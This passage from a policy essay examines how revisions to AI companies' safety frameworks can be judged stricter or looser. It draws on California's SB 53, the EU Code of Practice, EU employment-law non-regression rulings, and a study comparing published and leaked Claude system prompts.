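Version 3.2 went the opposite way, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request a review itself. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason doesn't show whether the threshold became stricter or looser, so a reader needs the redline to find out. Anthropic's version history lists redlines for 3.1 and later versions, but none for 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite.

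### Disputes about the text and disputes about trust

Some of these disagreements would end if the company answered a precise question, such as whether users could already waive the rule about side effects under the old Model Spec, whether version 3.3 counted a model that merely offsets a slowdown, or whether that version let reviewers divide a report between them. A company can settle each question by publishing an example with the right answer, which would also commit it to that answer later.

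Other people agree on what the text says but disagree about how the company will behave. For example, 200 employees are clearly fewer than the whole cleared staff, but whether this matters depends on which 200 Anthropic chooses and whether they would speak up. GovAI's concern about self-reporting is also about the company's behavior, since people could agree on what the new rules mean and still not know whether the company's reports will be candid.

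Asking who decides is the best way to predict what kind of dispute a change will cause. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway. A vague standard applied by an independent body can restrain a company more than a precise rule that the company interprets itself, so the answers to the six questions have to be read together. If an edit replaces a list of required controls with a requirement for a "strong argument", whether the policy becomes stricter or looser depends on how that phrase is interpreted, usually by the company itself.

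### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union both regulate changes to safety frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

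The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date and at least state-of-the-art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office the updated framework within five business days.

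| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes count? | material modifications | any update |
| Must the company give reasons? | yes | yes |
| Who sees the new version? | the public, possibly with redactions | the AI Office, and the public in summary if necessary |
| Must the company state the direction? | no | no |

Neither set of rules requires a company to say whether a change makes its framework stricter or looser. Under SB 53, a company has the same duty to publish and explain a change whether it halves its safeguards or doubles them. The Code comes closer, since a full account of how a framework changed should let the AI Office work out whether it became stricter or looser. The Code's state-of-the-art requirement also sets a kind of minimum, but a company well above it could loosen its framework and still comply.

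SB 53 may provide an indirect check because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule by describing a clear loosening as "strengthened protections", but probably not by describing it as "greater flexibility".

Both regimes could also require developers to label each changed provision as stricter, looser, mixed or dependent on interpretation, and to give an example of conduct that the change newly allows or forbids. This would take little extra work. Companies would still assess their own changes, but an outsider can check a specific example much more easily than a general justification.

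A reviewer also has to find the right document. Anthropic states in a footnote that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk", not a legal definition, and that separate compliance frameworks address the requirements of laws such as SB 53. Anthropic could therefore change the policy without changing the framework it must legally follow, or the reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec probably falls outside both regimes, since it mainly describes how models should behave and OpenAI has a separate framework for severe risks.

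### How a court judged a mixed change

European employment law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. When EU countries implement a directive, they may be tempted to cut rights their own laws already provide, so several directives contain non-regression clauses. Under the clause in the EU's 1999 agreement on fixed-term work, implementing the agreement isn't a valid ground for reducing the "general level of protection" for workers in its field.

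The Court of Justice explained this clause in *Angelidaki* (2009), a case about people who had worked for Greek local authorities on fixed-term contracts. A Greek law from 1920 allowed such contracts to be treated as permanent if nothing about the work justified a time limit. A 2004 decree removed or restricted that remedy in the public sector and left workers on a first or only contract without its protection. But it also introduced measures against the abuse of repeated contracts, so a provision-by-provision comparison gives a mixed result.

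The Court set two conditions for a breach of the clause:

1. The reduction must be connected with implementing the agreement.
2. It must affect the general level of protection, which means that it has to be large enough to affect the national law on fixed-term work as a whole.

The Greek decree could therefore be upheld if its reductions affected only a limited category of fixed-term workers, or if the new measures against abuse offset those reductions. The Court left it to the Greek courts to decide whether either condition was met.

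The first condition concerns the reason for a change. In *Mangold* (2005), Germany had lowered the age at which employers could freely use fixed-term contracts from 58 to 52. The Court accepted that this reduced protection, but found no breach of the non-regression clause because the aim was to help older unemployed people find work. (It objected to the law on other grounds, as age discrimination.)

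The second condition gives an answer for mixed changes, which set inclusion can't, because it allows gains to make up for losses. But the Court supplied no scale for weighing one against the other, so a national judge has to decide how many workers count as a "limited category" and how much protection against abuse is worth the loss of a permanent contract. Weighting requests by harm raises the same difficulties, but the national judge is independent of both sides and has to give reasons.

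If a similar clause applied to AI safety frameworks, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would probably pass, because its looser provisions are narrow and the new rule on redactions offsets them a little. Version 3.0 would be much harder to judge. It changed the central commitment, so it clearly affected the policy as a whole, and a judge would have to decide whether better reporting makes up for a weaker promise to stop. The company could also argue that it acted because of competition, not a new law, which might end the case under the first condition.

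The clause may also lead an AI company to promise less in the first place, if it knows that it can never lower its general level of protection. Employment law has this problem to a smaller degree, because elected governments set the original level and workers can vote.

### When the published text isn't the text in use

All of these checks assume that the published rules are the ones in force. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, tested this assumption for system prompts. They collected 407 prompts from 62 companies. Other people had extracted most of these prompts from products without permission. For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked prompt with the one Anthropic had published.

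| Average of five Claude prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |

The published prompts appear to be mainly about safety, while the leaked ones are mostly instructions for using tools. This doesn't mean the rules in use are weaker, because the leaked prompts contain more safety text in total. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,800 words about safety in a leaked prompt and 1,060 in a published one. For four of the five models, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appear in the leaked version. For Sonnet 4.6, only 38% do.

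For an agent, the unpublished part of the prompt may be more important than the published part. An instruction about when to edit a file or open a web page determines what the agent is allowed to do, even if a classifier labels it "tools". An outsider who compared only the published prompts would miss any change to these instructions. Published prompts for the Sonnet models changed by an average of 1,319 words between releases, counting additions and deletions. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049.

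Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating the second figure as a record of real edits. Leaked prompts may be incomplete or altered, and two people may have captured different parts of the same prompt. In a small check of 48 passages, the program that sorted the text was right about 35, and about only four of the six it had labelled as safety policy. The matched comparison covers only one company, because the collections contained no similar archive of published prompts from any other. The evidence is enough to show that published prompts can leave out a great deal, but not how the missing rules changed.

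Training creates a further gap between published rules and model behavior. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's warning that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI can therefore tighten a rule in the Spec months before the change affects what a model does, and a model's behavior can still reflect a rule that OpenAI has removed.

An outside auditor could close part of the gap without the company having to publish everything. The auditor would read the old and new versions of the full prompt, answer the six questions for each changed provision, and publish only the directions. Anthropic already plans to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not the prompts its models receive.
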